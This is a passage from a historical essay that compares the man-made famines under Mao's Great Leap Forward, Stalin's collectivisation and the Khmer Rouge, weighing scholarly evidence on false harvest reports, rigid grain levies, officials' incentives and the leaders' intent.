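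The party also told peasants how to farm. It had them sow seed several times more thickly than usual, and many of the crowded seedlings died as they competed for light, water and nutrients. This practice, called close planting, came partly from the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who wrongly held that plants of the same species do not compete with one another. Under deep ploughing, teams dug down as far as a metre or more to encourage deeper roots. This took an enormous amount of labour and in many places buried the fertile topsoil under poorer earth. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, concludes from Chinese state archives that the Leap failed to improve farming from the beginning.

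Local officials in China competed to announce record crops, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September the claimed record for wheat was above 60 tonnes, and officials in Guangdong had claimed about 450 tonnes per hectare for rice. The real average for all grain that year was about 1.6 tonnes per hectare.

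Few people in the system had any reason to correct these claims. The press celebrated them, and because private markets were closed, people could not see a shortage reflected in rising food prices. Xue Muqiao, head of the national statistics bureau, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the true figures in case Beijing asked for them later.

The central government discounted the harvest reports it received, but by far too little. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, estimated the year's harvest at 425 million tons after allowing for exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million, still nearly twice the real harvest. Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with the expected surplus. Mao proposed planting less grain to rest the soil, and the area sown fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116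 million in 1959.

### How a false report emptied a village

Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes of grain and needs 75 for food and seed, but its leaders report 200. The state takes 30 per cent of the reported harvest, or 60 tonnes, which leaves the village with 40, barely half of what it needs. If the leaders had reported the true harvest, the state would have taken 30 tonnes and left 70, which would have meant a hungry year but probably not mass death.

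The exaggeration turned a levy of 30 per cent into one of 60 per cent. In general, the real levy is the official rate multiplied by the reported harvest and divided by the true one. Fan and colleagues give the exaggeration for 22 provinces in 1958. Officials in Sichuan, the most populous province, reported twice the true harvest, as in the example. Those in Shandong reported about four times the true harvest, so a 30 per cent levy on their figure would have exceeded the province's entire harvest. Officials in Jilin exaggerated least, by 13 per cent.

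Collectors who could not find the missing grain blamed peasants for hiding it. This was plausible because villages had often under-reported their harvests to keep more food, and the government had long campaigned against the practice. Collectors then searched for hidden grain and took food from villages that had none to spare.

According to *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, an article by Frank Dikötter, Mao ordered the party in March 1959 to procure up to a third of all available grain. It took less than that. In the 19 provinces that Meng and colleagues studied, the state took 15 per cent of the harvest in 1957 and 24 per cent in 1959, not counting grain it sold back to the countryside. Between those years the harvest fell from 133 to 123 million tons.

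China exported a net 4.16 million tons of grain in 1959, more than in any other year of the 1950s and 1960s, and about 2.7 million in 1960. The 1959 exports could have fed about 22 million people for a year at the ration that Meng and colleagues consider enough for heavy labour. The state also had 16.5 million tons in its granaries in 1960.

The communal kitchens, which had served generous meals at first, ran out of food early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. Starving peasants ate seed and unripe crops, as Soviet peasants had eaten their seed in 1931. They were also too weak to do as much work in the fields, and the next harvest was even smaller. The famine eased only after the government sent grain into the countryside in 1961, imported 5.8 million tons, moved workers back to their villages and let families cook and grow some food for themselves.

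### Fixed levies in a bad year

A levy of 24 per cent was far below the 60 per cent in the example and should have left the countryside with enough to eat on average. Meng and colleagues calculate that rural people kept about 2,300 calories a day each from the 1959 harvest. They put the average need at about 1,870 calories for heavy labour and healthy child growth, and at about 800 for bare survival. The survival figure is an extrapolation and looks very low for people doing hard work, and the official statistics may overstate what was left. Even so, by their estimates the state would have had to take 73 per cent of the harvest to push the average below survival level, and they conclude that some villages must have had far less than others.

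The way the state set its levies can explain part of this inequality. Suppose two farming regions each need 80 tonnes of grain. The state expects the first to produce 100 tonnes and the second 120, so it fixes levies of 20 and 40 in advance, which should leave each region with 80. Then both harvests fall by a tenth, to 90 and 108. The state still collects 20 and 40, leaving the regions with 70 and 68, so both go hungry and the more productive region has the larger shortage.

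The two regions together grew 198 tonnes and needed only 160, so nobody had to starve. Each region's shortage equals its production gap, which is Meng and colleagues' term for the difference between the expected harvest and the real one. The gap is 10 tonnes in the first region and 12 in the second, because both harvests fell a tenth short and the second was expected to be larger.

In practice, officials generally based targets on past harvests, and since checking a harvest often took more than a year, their figures were usually at least two years old. Meng and colleagues found that more people died in China's famine where food production was higher, the reverse of the usual pattern in market economies. Since they did not trust the reported harvests, they estimated each province's output from its weather, soil, land area and rural population. In normal years, death rates were not clearly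 higher or lower in provinces that grew more grain per head. During the famine, a province with twice the grain output per head had about 10 per cent more deaths.

They also compared 511 counties, using the 1990 census to count the survivors born in each year. Fewer people born during the famine had survived in the counties with better growing conditions. This is useful support because it doesn't depend on death rates or harvest figures from Mao's officials.

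Finally, they estimated how much the state would have expected each province to produce, and examined how death rates varied with the gap between expected and actual production. By this method, the inflexible levies explain 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths, and other causes account for the rest. They describe the calculation as crude. It cannot separate deaths that occurred because the state took too much grain from those that occurred because it was slow to send grain back.

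Fan and colleagues object that the system was not naturally so rigid. Between 1954 and 1962, provinces whose harvests fell generally handed over less grain, except in 1959 and 1960. When floods hit Hubei in 1954, the state cut its grain levy from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons and sent in 450,000 tons. Fan and colleagues blame the failure of 1959 and 1960 on false reports. After Mao purged Peng Dehuai in 1959, officials had even more reason to report good news. By that year, provincial officials were already selling more grain back to peasants where the famine was worse, but the central government did not systematically move less grain out of the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

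This is a good objection to blaming the famine on slow administration alone. It is less of a problem for the estimate of 32 to 43 per cent, which measures the effect of levies that did not adjust, whatever the reason. Meng and colleagues themselves think inflexible levies and false reports made each other worse. After the famine, the government kept much the same system but took a smaller share. In the example, levies of 5 and 25 tonnes would have left 85 and 83 tonnes after the bad harvest, and neither region would have gone hungry.

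### Officials who wanted promotion

Some provincial leaders collected far more grain than others, and Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, argued that their career prospects explain much of the difference. The party's Central Committee had full members and, one rank below, alternate members. *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley 2011) explains that the Politburo above them had only about 20 seats, which were very hard to get without a record in the revolutionary wars. A full member who lacked that record had little left to gain, but an alternate member could still hope for the extra privileges and power of full membership, and so had more reason to impress Mao.

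Kung and Chen measured political radicalism by excessive grain procurement and compared provinces by the rank of their leaders. Where the leader was an alternate member of the Party's Central Committee, excess procurement was about 3 per cent higher and the excess death rate 1.11 per thousand higher. They concluded that rank alone explained nearly 17 per cent of the excess death rate. If that is right, many officials took too much grain out of ambition, and Mao only had to make clear what he would reward.

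Kung and Chen's numbers can no longer be relied on. *Expression of Concern* (2023), issued by the American Political Science Review, which had published their article, warned that errors in how they compiled their indicators and reported their models may make the core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can simply rerun the analysis. The errors may also affect the lower of the estimates by Meng and colleagues, which controls for political zeal using five measures, one of them from Kung and Chen's data. Without those controls, their estimate was 43 per cent.

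Before the warning appeared, Kung (2014) had returned to the question in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, comparing leaders just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. Men so close in rank should have differed little except in what they stood to gain, so this comparison is a better test of ambition. The difference in procurement near the line was three times the average difference between the two groups. But China had only about two dozen provinces, so few leaders can have been close to the line, and a few unusual men could have produced the result.

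Garnaut, who mapped the famine from the age groups in the 2000 census, suggests a rival explanation, that a local leader's radicalism depended heavily on where he served. Planners wanted to move as much grain as possible from areas they had designated as having a surplus, using the few modern transport routes. A leader in a fertile province with good railways therefore faced heavier demands than one in a remote province, and meeting them could make him look like a zealot whatever his ambitions were.

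## How did the Khmer Rouge try to reach communism at once?

The Khmer Rouge also planned to pay for industry with grain, but they changed people's lives much faster than Stalin or Mao had. Forced collectivisation began twelve years after the revolution in Russia, and the people's communes came nearly nine years after Mao's victory in China. The Khmer Rouge began emptying Cambodia's capital on the day they took it. Within about a year they had abolished money, closed the markets and put most of the population into cooperatives.

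The Khmer Rouge expected industry to take longer. Heder and Pheana (2026), in *Kampuchea-China Economic Relations as Indicated by Official Democratic Kampuchea Records*, describe a secret meeting in May 1975 at which the party's Central Committee planned for Cambodia to have modern agriculture in five to ten years and an industrial economy in fifteen to twenty. Part of the evidence is Pol Pot's explanation of the later economic plan, which Chandler, Kiernan and Boua published in *Pol Pot Plans the Future* (1988), a collection of confidential party documents.

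The leaders had a military reason to hurry. By 1971 they regarded Vietnam as Cambodia's long-term "acute enemy", according to the *Guide to the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia*, from the United Nations-backed tribunal that tried the surviving leaders. Vietnam had far more people and a larger army. To raise the birth rate, Khmer Rouge officials paired off men and women, many of them strangers to each other, and forced them to marry and have sex.

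### The evacuation of Phnom Penh

Khmer Rouge soldiers entered Phnom Penh on the morning of 17 April 1975 and immediately began ordering people to leave. They forced out at least two million people, on journeys that lasted from several days to several weeks (Saling 2014, *Trial Chamber Finds Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan Guilty*). Soldiers killed some who refused to go, and many others died of hunger, exhaustion or illness on the road. The soldiers called the evacuation temporary, but the party never let the residents return.

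Nuon Chea, the party's deputy secretary, told the tribunal that people had to move "so that they would have food to eat", according to The Phnom Penh Post's *City's evacuation defended*. Phnom Penh was overcrowded because refugees from the war had raised its population to several million, according to the indictment in the ECCC's *Movement of the Population from Phnom Penh (Phase 1)*.

The judges rejected this defence and found that the leaders had acted for ideological reasons. The Khmer Rouge had been forcibly moving people within their territory since as early as 1970, before the emergency in Phnom Penh. They also received food from China. The first ship carrying rice docked on 30 April, less than two weeks after the city fell, and China had delivered about 60,000 tonnes by the end of October, enough to give two million people half a kilogram a day for two months. Heder and Pheana cannot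 trace all of it, but they think it fed the state's own institutions and forces. The party kept the shipments secret and told the public that the country relied on its own strength.

The leaders had several motives for emptying the cities. *Case 002/01* in the International Crimes Database lists neutralising enemies, eliminating social classes and averting rebellion. Saling adds that the leaders feared city people would corrupt their cadres, the officials who carried out party policy. They also wanted farm workers. In October 1975 the party's radio station called the evacuees "a new important additional force" in agriculture.

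### Cooperatives and "new people"

The Khmer Rouge shut the banks, abolished the currency and free markets, and confiscated private property, as the US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes. Cooperatives replaced private farms, schools, clinics and much of family life. Their members increasingly had to eat in communal halls. Without money or markets, someone whose ration was too small had no lawful way to get more food.

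The party also closed the pagodas and forced monks to give up their robes. A party document of September 1975 predicted that 90 to 95 per cent of the monks would disappear, so that they "will no longer cause any worry".

Cadres divided the population into "base people" from the countryside and "new people" from the cities and towns. The ECCC's *Summary of Judgement in Case 002/02* (2018) found that hunger, overwork and disease hit new people especially hard in Tram Kak, a district in the south-west. Most of the inmates whom guards killed on arrival at the local prison were also new people.

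Cadres treated the people evacuated from Phnom Penh in April 1975 as suspects because they had been on the enemy's side of the lines when the war ended. This had little to do with Marxist ideas of class. Many of the people in the city were peasants who had fled the war. The party itself held that more than 95 per cent of Cambodians had been poor or lower-middle peasants before the war, and its radio station suggested that most evacuees belonged to that group.

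### Three tonnes per hectare

In 1976 the party drew up a Four-Year Plan for 1977 to 1980. Dy says in *The Four Year Plan (1977-1980)* that the leaders wrote the plan hastily. It called for an average yield of three tonnes of paddy (unmilled rice) per hectare, compared with about one tonne before the war.

The planners expected irrigation and labour to make up the difference. Most Cambodian rice depended on the monsoon, which lasts from May to October, and most fields produced one crop a year. The planners reasoned that with enough dams and canals, fields would also have water in the dry months and could produce a second crop. They had few machines, so people would have to do most of the digging by hand. In the first year, China sent free goods that included two million hoes and 200,000 shovels, but only about 300 tractors. At its busiest, the 1st January Dam in central Cambodia had between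 20,000 and 40,000 workers.

The party meant to export surplus rice and use the money to buy materials for industry. "If we can have rice, we can have everything," Pol Pot said in 1978. But from 1975 to 1978, Cambodia's exports to China were worth only about a quarter of the goods it received from China, or about $45 million against about $186 million, according to Chinese trade statistics in Heder and Pheana. These figures cover all goods, not just rice, and the total for goods from China may include gifts.

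The leaders demanded still higher yields before the plan had begun. In June 1976 the party magazine defined modern agriculture as yielding six tonnes per hectare, and the leaders later raised this to eight or more. A Central Committee letter of June 1977 asked for three to six tonnes, according to the ECCC's *Tram Kok Cooperatives*. In DC-Cam's *Between Projected Increasing Rice Yields and Mass Hunger*, Yin Thap, a former cooperative chief, recalled orders for two to three tonnes and for two or three crops a year.

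### How the target turned into hunger

Suppose a cooperative of 3,000 people farms 1,000 hectares and needs 900 tonnes of paddy for food and 100 for seed. If it meets the target, it harvests 3,000 tonnes and can send 2,000 to the state. But suppose it harvests only 1,200 tonnes, slightly more than before the war. Even if the state takes just 500 tonnes, a quarter of the planned surplus, the cooperative keeps only 700. After setting aside seed, it has 600 tonnes for food, two-thirds of what it needs.

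People would also have had less to eat than the planners thought, because the planners probably overestimated how much rice is left after milling removes the husk and bran. In party documents, they generally assumed that 100 kilograms of paddy would produce 60 kilograms of rice. Heder and Pheana think the real figure was lower, perhaps 50. In the example, each person would get about 330 grams of rice a day at the planners' rate and about 270 at the lower one.

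People went hungry even in districts that the party held up as models. In 1977 the Central Committee honoured Tram Kak and two other districts for meeting the three-tonne target on poor soil and sending the state a lot of rice, according to DC-Cam's *Honorary Red Flag Letter to the Central Committee, 1977* (1977). The tribunal found that Tram Kak had periods of acute food shortage and that people died as a result. Local officials may have exaggerated the harvest, as officials in China had, or collected too much of a real one.

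Local officials had good reason to hide a shortfall. The party counted "saboteurs" among its enemies, and the ECCC found that the party persecuted people who could not meet its goals. Orders and reports moved only up and down the hierarchy, so a district chief could not easily compare results with a neighbouring district. Only the Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party, had a broad view of the country.

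Workers who fell behind also risked losing food. At the Trapeang Thma Dam in the north-west, unit chiefs monitored each person's output, punished those who missed their quota, and threatened them with smaller rations or death. A smaller ration would have left a worker weaker and less able to meet the next quota.

### Deaths from hunger and deaths from violence

By Heuveline's median estimates, hunger, disease and exhaustion killed about 800,000 Cambodians, and violence killed more. The two kinds of death are hard to separate on the worksites, where some workers died of the conditions and guards killed others.

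The tribunal classed many deaths from hunger and overwork as murder. It used a standard called *dolus eventualis*, which covers people who know that their conduct is likely to kill and accept the risk. On appeal, Khieu Samphan, the regime's head of state, disputed that people had starved to death at Tram Kak and argued that factors beyond the authorities' control could have caused the deadly conditions at Trapeang Thma. The judges rejected both arguments in the ECCC's *Transcript of Appeal Judgment* (2022). Their ruling concerns particular sites and does not mean the leaders wanted people to starve.

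### What the leaders took from Paris, Stalin and Mao

Pol Pot studied in France and returned to Cambodia in 1953. Khieu Samphan belonged to a circle of left-wing Cambodian students in Paris while he worked on his doctorate. Former members of the circle recalled reading Stalin there, but their recollections do not show how much Stalin influenced their policies twenty years later.

The party's founding principles included Marxism-Leninism and democratic centralism, the rule that members must obey decisions from above. Stalin ran his party by this rule, but the Cambodians need not have taken it from him, because Communist parties in many other countries followed it too. The influence of Mao's China is easier to document. The Khmer Rouge called their programme a "great leap forward". Their word for "mastery" or "autonomy", which they used constantly when praising self-reliance, was a Khmer version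 of a term that Chinese and Vietnamese Communists used.

The evidence that the whole programme came from Paris is weak. Neither Stalin nor Mao had emptied his capital or abolished money. Nuon Chea, who wrote the party's statute with Pol Pot, had belonged to the Thai Communist Party. Of the 21 people at the Cambodian party's first congress in 1960, 14 came from rural areas.

It is also unclear whether the leaders knew that Mao's Great Leap Forward had ended in famine. Nobody had yet measured the famine's toll, so the Khmer Rouge may have thought they were copying a success.

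### Killing by ethnicity

The Cham, a Muslim people with their own language, were Cambodia's largest minority in 1975. At first the party tried to make them live like Khmers, the country's majority. Cadres banned daily prayers and the Cham language, burned Korans and forced people to eat pork. After Cham rebellions in September and October 1975, the party scattered Cham from the east among Khmer villages elsewhere. In 1977 and 1978 it killed large numbers of Cham. At Trea Village, cadres checked each prisoner, killed those they judged to be Cham, and spared the others.

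The party expelled ethnic Vietnamese until late 1976, and from April 1977 it set out to kill those who remained. It held that Vietnamese ethnicity passed through the mother. If a Vietnamese woman had married a Khmer man, cadres targeted her and her children but spared her husband. If only the father was Vietnamese, they spared the mother and children.

In law, genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, so it does not cover the many Khmers whom the party killed as class or political enemies, including officials of the defeated government. In November 2018 the tribunal convicted Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan of genocide against the Vietnamese, but only Nuon Chea of genocide against the Cham. *Trial Chamber Case 002/02 Against Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan* (2020) explains that the Cham conviction was based on his responsibility for his subordinates' crimes.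 According to *Khmer Rouge leaders found guilty of genocide*, the judges could not establish genocidal intent in his case.

Nuon Chea died in 2019, before the tribunal decided his appeal. On 22 September 2022 the appeal judges upheld Khieu Samphan's conviction for genocide against the Vietnamese. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on the ECCC* (2022) notes that this was the only genocide charge the tribunal decided on appeal. No higher court reviewed the finding of genocide against the Cham.

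The trial judges connected these crimes with the party's ideal of equality. They found that the party targeted minorities, Buddhists and former officials to create an atheistic society without ethnic, religious or class differences. This explains the early persecution of the Cham fairly well, because if everyone has to live alike, people who insist on their own language or diet are defying the revolution.

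Equality is a much weaker explanation for the killings of 1977 and 1978. A party that only wanted everyone to live alike would have had no reason to ask who a child's mother was, since people can't change their ancestry by conforming. Fear of Vietnam and a racial idea of the nation better explain why the party killed people for their descent. The killings became worse as the conflict with Vietnam escalated, and by then, according to the ECCC, protecting the "Khmer race" had become a top priority. The ideal of equality made these killings easier, because it had already left minorities with no accepted right to be different.

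## Were the deaths caused by false beliefs or by bad values?

Suppose a grain collector orders a search for hidden grain in a hungry village, and a colleague who has already looked tells him there is none. If he calls off the search, a false belief was to blame. If he believes the colleague but takes the villagers' potatoes anyway, because he thinks such people deserve to go hungry, his values are to blame. Or he may have the colleague arrested and keep searching.

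A false belief is a mistake about the world, such as the idea that sowing wheat very thickly gives a bigger crop. A defect of values is a failure to care about something that matters, such as the life of a class enemy. The collector who arrests his colleague is refusing to learn, which is more than an error because he was offered the truth and acted to avoid it. Hardly anyone wants ignorance for its own sake, and a ruler who refuses to learn is usually protecting his plan, his position or his good opinion of himself.

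One way to tell false beliefs from bad values is to ask whether a leader with the same values but accurate beliefs would have chosen a different policy. The best available evidence is how Lenin, Stalin and Mao responded when bad news reached them, because each piece of it partly corrected their beliefs.

The test has limits, because a leader who ignores a report may not believe it. The answer also depends on how many false beliefs one corrects. Stalin could have learned the true size of the harvest and still thought that peasants were hiding grain. He could also have learned that they were hiding nothing and still expected collective farms to succeed within a few years. If he had lost enough of his false beliefs, he would no longer have been a Communist, and we could learn little from the test about the man who actually ruled. The test also doesn't settle whether someone who learned enough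 would come to hold better values.

### Lenin changes course

By early 1921 the seizure of grain had provoked peasant revolts across Russia. In March the sailors of the Kronstadt naval base, once among the Bolsheviks' strongest supporters, also rebelled. Lenin replaced the seizures with a fixed tax in kind and let peasants sell what they had left, which began the New Economic Policy. He did change a ruinous policy after seeing its results, but peasants had been suffering under it since 1918, and he gave way only when armed revolts threatened his government.

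Lenin handled the famine of 1921–22 very differently from the way Stalin handled the famine of 1932–33. Davies and Wheatcroft (2006) point out in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33* that Lenin's government openly admitted the famine and accepted foreign aid, much of it American, which saved many lives.

In *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited* (2007), Ellman argues that the Bolsheviks always judged a famine by whether it helped or harmed the revolution. In 1921 they governed Russia and wanted to win over foreign workers, so it suited them to fight the famine. In 1922–23 they exported grain to revive industry while famine was still widespread and the Americans were still bringing in relief. Those exports are better evidence that Lenin's government put its programme ahead of hungry people than the recollection Ellman quotes in *The Role of Leadership Perceptions and of Intent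 in the Soviet Famine* (2005). It comes from V. Vodovozov, who knew Lenin during the famine of 1891–92. According to Vodovozov, Lenin, then 21, argued against feeding the starving because hunger would drive peasants into the towns and destroy their faith in the tsar. Vodovozov gave this account more than thirty years later, and one of Lenin's biographers disputes it.

### Stalin's pause of March 1930

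The first drive to collectivise, in the winter of 1929–30, caused far more unrest than Stalin had expected. On 2 March 1930 he published an article, "Dizzy with Success", that announced a softer policy and blamed local officials for "excesses" he had himself encouraged. Millions of peasants left the new collective farms. The party later resumed the drive.

Stalin had learned that he was moving too fast, but he doesn't seem to have asked whether collective farms would grow less food. Blaming local officials made it easier not to ask. According to Davies and Wheatcroft, as late as the summer of 1931 he expected a record harvest that year. They also report that the government first planned to export 6.2 million tons of grain from the 1932 harvest but exported only 1.8 million. A government that saw famine coming would hardly have planned to export so much, so false beliefs caused much of the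 damage at this stage.

### What Stalin did with news of the famine

Warnings arrived well before deaths peaked. In *A letter of April 9, 1932*, a visitor to collective farms near Novosibirsk in Siberia told Sergo Ordzhonikidze, a close friend of Stalin, that he had found famine and a huge shortage of seed everywhere he went. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Red Famine' chronicles the ruin wrought upon Ukraine by Joseph Stalin*, some senior Bolsheviks were horrified that summer by what they saw from their trains, and a few dared to tell Stalin. *Famine in Ukraine*, a collection of translated Soviet documents, quotes Stalin's reply to a Ukrainian party representative who asked him to help the starving: "You've made up a fable about famine, thinking to frighten us." The collection also shows what could happen to officials who tried to spare their districts.

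In December 1932 Stalin circulated a police file from Orekhov, a Ukrainian district whose leaders had told collective farms not to deliver their full quotas. One farm chairman testified that the district secretary knew the quota was unrealistic and had told him to act as if he accepted it. Stalin called the officials swindlers and enemies with party cards in their pockets, and wanted them imprisoned for five to ten years. He sent the file to district party secretaries throughout the Soviet Union, who could see that they might be imprisoned for giving an honest view of a quota. The chairman also testified that his farm met its quota in two and a half days once these officials had gone. Stalin could read that as proof that the grain had been there all along, although the chairman was talking to police interrogators and did not mention how much food his farm had left.

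On 22 January 1933 Stalin and Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, signed the *Directive of the Central Committee on preventing the mass departure* of starving peasants. They acknowledged that peasants were leaving Ukraine and the Kuban, in the North Caucasus, "for bread", but said that enemies of Soviet power and Polish agents had organised the movement to turn people further north against the collective farms. They ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving and to arrest those who had already got out. The next day the Ukrainian leadership told railway stations to stop selling peasants tickets out of Ukraine unless they had a certificate showing they had been recruited for work elsewhere (Holodomor Education, *Directive in Connection With Mass Departure*, 1933). By 20 March the police had caught 225,000 people and sent nearly 196,000 of them home, many to villages without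 food. Ellman thinks the ban may have caused 150,000 deaths.

If Stalin really believed in the Polish agents, correcting that belief would have removed his stated reason for the ban. But he also wanted the ban because he feared what the refugees would tell people in the north, and their accounts were largely true. He wanted to keep the news from foreigners too. In February, after American correspondents had reported on the Kuban, he demanded in *I.V. Stalin's note to L.M. Kaganovich and V.M. Molotov* (1933) that the government forbid them to travel around the country.

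### Sholokhov's letter

The novelist Mikhail Sholokhov lived in Veshenskaya, a Cossack settlement on the river Don. On 4 April 1933 he sent Stalin a long letter describing how officials there had collected 593 tons of grain. *From the correspondence between M.A.Sholokhov and I.V. Stalin* (1933) contains the letter and Stalin's reply. Officials had turned 1,090 families out of their homes in twenty degrees of frost and forbidden the neighbours to take them in. One woman walked around her village all night asking to warm her baby, and in the morning the child froze to death in her arms. Collectors beat people, locked them barefoot in freezing barns, set fire to their kerosene-soaked skirts and staged mock executions. Sholokhov insisted that officials had made these abuses the accepted method throughout the region.

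Stalin replied to Sholokhov on 6 May and did not dispute the facts. He wrote that the food Sholokhov had asked for was already on its way or delivered, that an investigator was coming, and that the guilty must be punished. But he told Sholokhov that he saw only one side. Stalin wrote that the region's "respected grain growers" had carried out a go-slow strike and were willing to leave the workers and the Red Army without bread, and that they were waging a "quiet" war against Soviet power, without bloodshed.

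Here Stalin had detailed information from someone he trusted enough to thank, and it changed what he did for one district. But he still believed, probably sincerely, that the peasants had started the fight. If someone had persuaded him otherwise, he might have collected less grain. But no belief about a strike can explain leaving a baby in the snow, since a baby can't take part in one. Stalin called such acts outrages, and said they happened when officials trying to curb the enemy accidentally hit friends. He said far less about what officials owed to the families of people they had correctly identified as enemies.

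More accurate harvest figures would not have corrected the party's view that some people had less right to food, which had already shaped its rationing rules before the famine. According to Ellman, the party ended rations for "kulak and bourgeois elements" in September 1918, and in November 1930 it barred kulaks from the shops that distributed rationed food. In February 1933, with the famine near its peak, Stalin quoted Lenin's version of a biblical saying, that whoever does not work shall not eat, and applied it to idle collective farmers. An official report of 22 March found that rural organisations were taking the slogan literally and letting people die.

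### Did Stalin mean to starve the peasants?

Robert Conquest's *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986) popularised the view that Stalin organised the famine to crush Ukrainian nationalism and peasant resistance, as Penner (1998) recounts. But in a 2003 letter to Davies and Wheatcroft, Conquest denied holding that Stalin "purposely inflicted the 1933 famine". He argued that Stalin saw the famine coming and could have prevented it, but put other Soviet interests ahead of feeding the starving and so "consciously" abetted it.

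Anne Applebaum, who wrote *Red Famine*, told Golitsina of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that collectivisation and grain seizures had started a general Soviet famine, and that in the autumn of 1932 Stalin decided to use it against Ukraine. She calls the result "a famine within a famine", in a passage quoted in an American Academy piece also titled *Red Famine*. She told Euromaidan Press that whether Stalin's main goal was to eliminate Ukrainians is a legitimate subject of historical argument.

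Davies and Wheatcroft think Stalin was ruthless but did not set out to starve anyone. Between August 1932 and January 1933 the government cut the grain quota for Ukraine's peasants three times, from 5.83 to 3.77 million tons. Between February and July 1933 the Politburo secretly approved small amounts of food for the countryside in 35 decisions. Grain stocks that July were at most 2 million tons, less than two months' supply, so the shortage was real. No document proposes starvation, and Stalin's closest colleagues wrote to him in secret about hunger as an evil to be reduced. Davies and Wheatcroft ask how anyone could have carried out a starvation policy if neither the party leaders nor the secret police knew about it.

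That is a strong argument against a secret plan. The quota cuts are weaker evidence of concern for peasants. Davies and Wheatcroft themselves say that the cuts were too small to prevent mass starvation, and that officials needed a great deal of force to collect even the reduced amount. Ellman suggests that the cuts were made simply because there was less grain to take.

Ellman takes a middle position. He accepts that Stalin did not plan a famine when he began collectivisation, and that good harvests in 1931 and 1932 would have prevented one almost everywhere. He divides the causes of death into three groups: factors outside the government's control (such as drought), policies that killed people unintentionally, and policies meant to kill. He puts the shootings and some of the starvation of 1932–33 in the last group, but concedes that the intended famine deaths may have been a very small proportion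 of the total.

Part of Ellman's case rests on Stalin's reply to Sholokhov. Ellman translates one phrase in it as "a war by starvation" and suspects that Stalin was accusing the peasants of what he was doing to them. Another translator has "war to attrition", which makes the accusation much less specific. Davies and Wheatcroft reply, more convincingly, that Stalin always looked for scapegoats, and that blaming the peasants once the famine had reached its peak doesn't show that he had planned it.

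Ellman is more persuasive about what "intent" means. He cites a 1985 British ruling that allows a jury to infer that a defendant intended a death if it was a natural consequence of his actions and he foresaw it. Stalin exported grain during a famine and sent starving people back to starving villages. He ruled a peasant country with a long history of famine, so he very likely foresaw what would happen. Ellman treats the remaining question as whether Stalin was guilty of mass manslaughter or mass murder.

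Both sides agree that Stalin cared more about industrialisation than about peasants' lives. That is a defect of values whether or not he also wanted some peasants dead. Ellman finds nothing in the archives to show a conscious policy of genocide in Ukraine, but he finds that Stalin blamed the region's poor grain deliveries partly on the promotion of Ukrainian language and culture. In August 1932 Stalin wrote, "We may lose Ukraine." Applebaum's view that Stalin singled out Ukraine fits this evidence better than the idea that he wanted to destroy its people.

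### Peng Dehuai's letter

Mao was already correcting some of the Great Leap's excesses when party leaders met at Lushan in July 1959. In the preceding months he had told officials to lower their targets and stop exaggerating, and many at Lushan expected to continue that work. On 14 July Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, gave Mao a private letter in which he praised the Leap's achievements before criticising its false reports and "petty-bourgeois fanaticism". Mao distributed copies to the other leaders, and on 23 July he attacked Peng in front of them.

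Many of the problems Peng described in his letter were no worse than those Mao had admitted himself, but Mao treated the letter as an attack on his leadership. After he purged Peng, the party began a campaign against "right opportunists", which put anyone who reported a shortage under suspicion. Officials went back to their provinces in an atmosphere of terror and pushed Mao's policies harder, according to ChinaFile's *Who Killed More*. Most of the deaths came after they did.

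This was a particularly clear refusal to learn. That spring Mao had complained that even his deputy, Liu Shaoqi, was not frank with him, yet he destroyed Peng's career when Peng was frank.

The government began to reverse the Leap's policies in earnest in 1961, and Mao went along with it. His aims do not seem to have changed since 1959, so fuller information about the disaster probably helped change the policy, and he probably had not wanted the peasants dead. He may have been as worried about the towns, the army and the party's survival as Lenin had been in 1921.

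He and his colleagues still did not acknowledge the cause. According to Garnaut (2014), in *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine*, the prevailing view at a conference of seven thousand officials in January 1962 was that farming had suffered serious problems and there had been some deaths in isolated districts, mainly because of natural disasters, made worse by counter-revolutionaries in local government. Liu, who told the same conference that the disaster was mostly man-made in some places, was the most senior target of the Cultural Revolution four years later.

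### "Let half of the people die"

The most damaging remark attributed to Mao comes from a March 1959 meeting in Shanghai. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, Dikötter quotes him as saying that when food runs short he would rather "let half of the people die" and feed the rest properly. Dikötter places the quotation directly after Mao's order to procure up to a third of the grain. O'Neill, in *A calamity made by man*, calls the remark irrefutable proof that Mao knew about mass starvation and condoned it.

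Garnaut argued in 2013 that Dikötter had taken Mao's words out of context. On Garnaut's reading, Mao was talking about industrial construction, and the people who were to die were a figure of speech for projects to be cancelled. The country had started more big projects than it had the materials to finish, and Mao wanted to drop half of them so that the rest could go ahead.

The surviving records support Garnaut. O'Neill's fuller quotation begins with Mao warning that distributing resources evenly would ruin the Great Leap, a sentence missing from Dikötter's article. That is a natural thing to say about steel and machinery. The Wilson Center, which publishes historical documents, holds two versions of Mao's remarks. One, *Mao Zedong's Remarks at the March 25, 1959, Meeting in Shanghai*, covers both agriculture and industry, which leaves some room for Dikötter's reading. The other is titled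 *The Chairman's Interjections during Comrade Bo Yibo's Report on Industrial Production*, and that title alone makes it hard to treat the remark as an instruction about feeding peasants.

Defenders of Mao have welcomed this criticism. RUPE (2014), a left-wing Indian research group, cites Garnaut to criticize Dikötter's methods. But Garnaut himself has written at length against Chinese scholars who deny that there was a massive famine. The quotation should not count as evidence that Mao chose to let people starve. The case against Mao is strong enough without it, because he increased the pressure on the villages after Lushan, when he already knew that the Leap had gone badly wrong.

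### Why punishing bad news destroys the excuse

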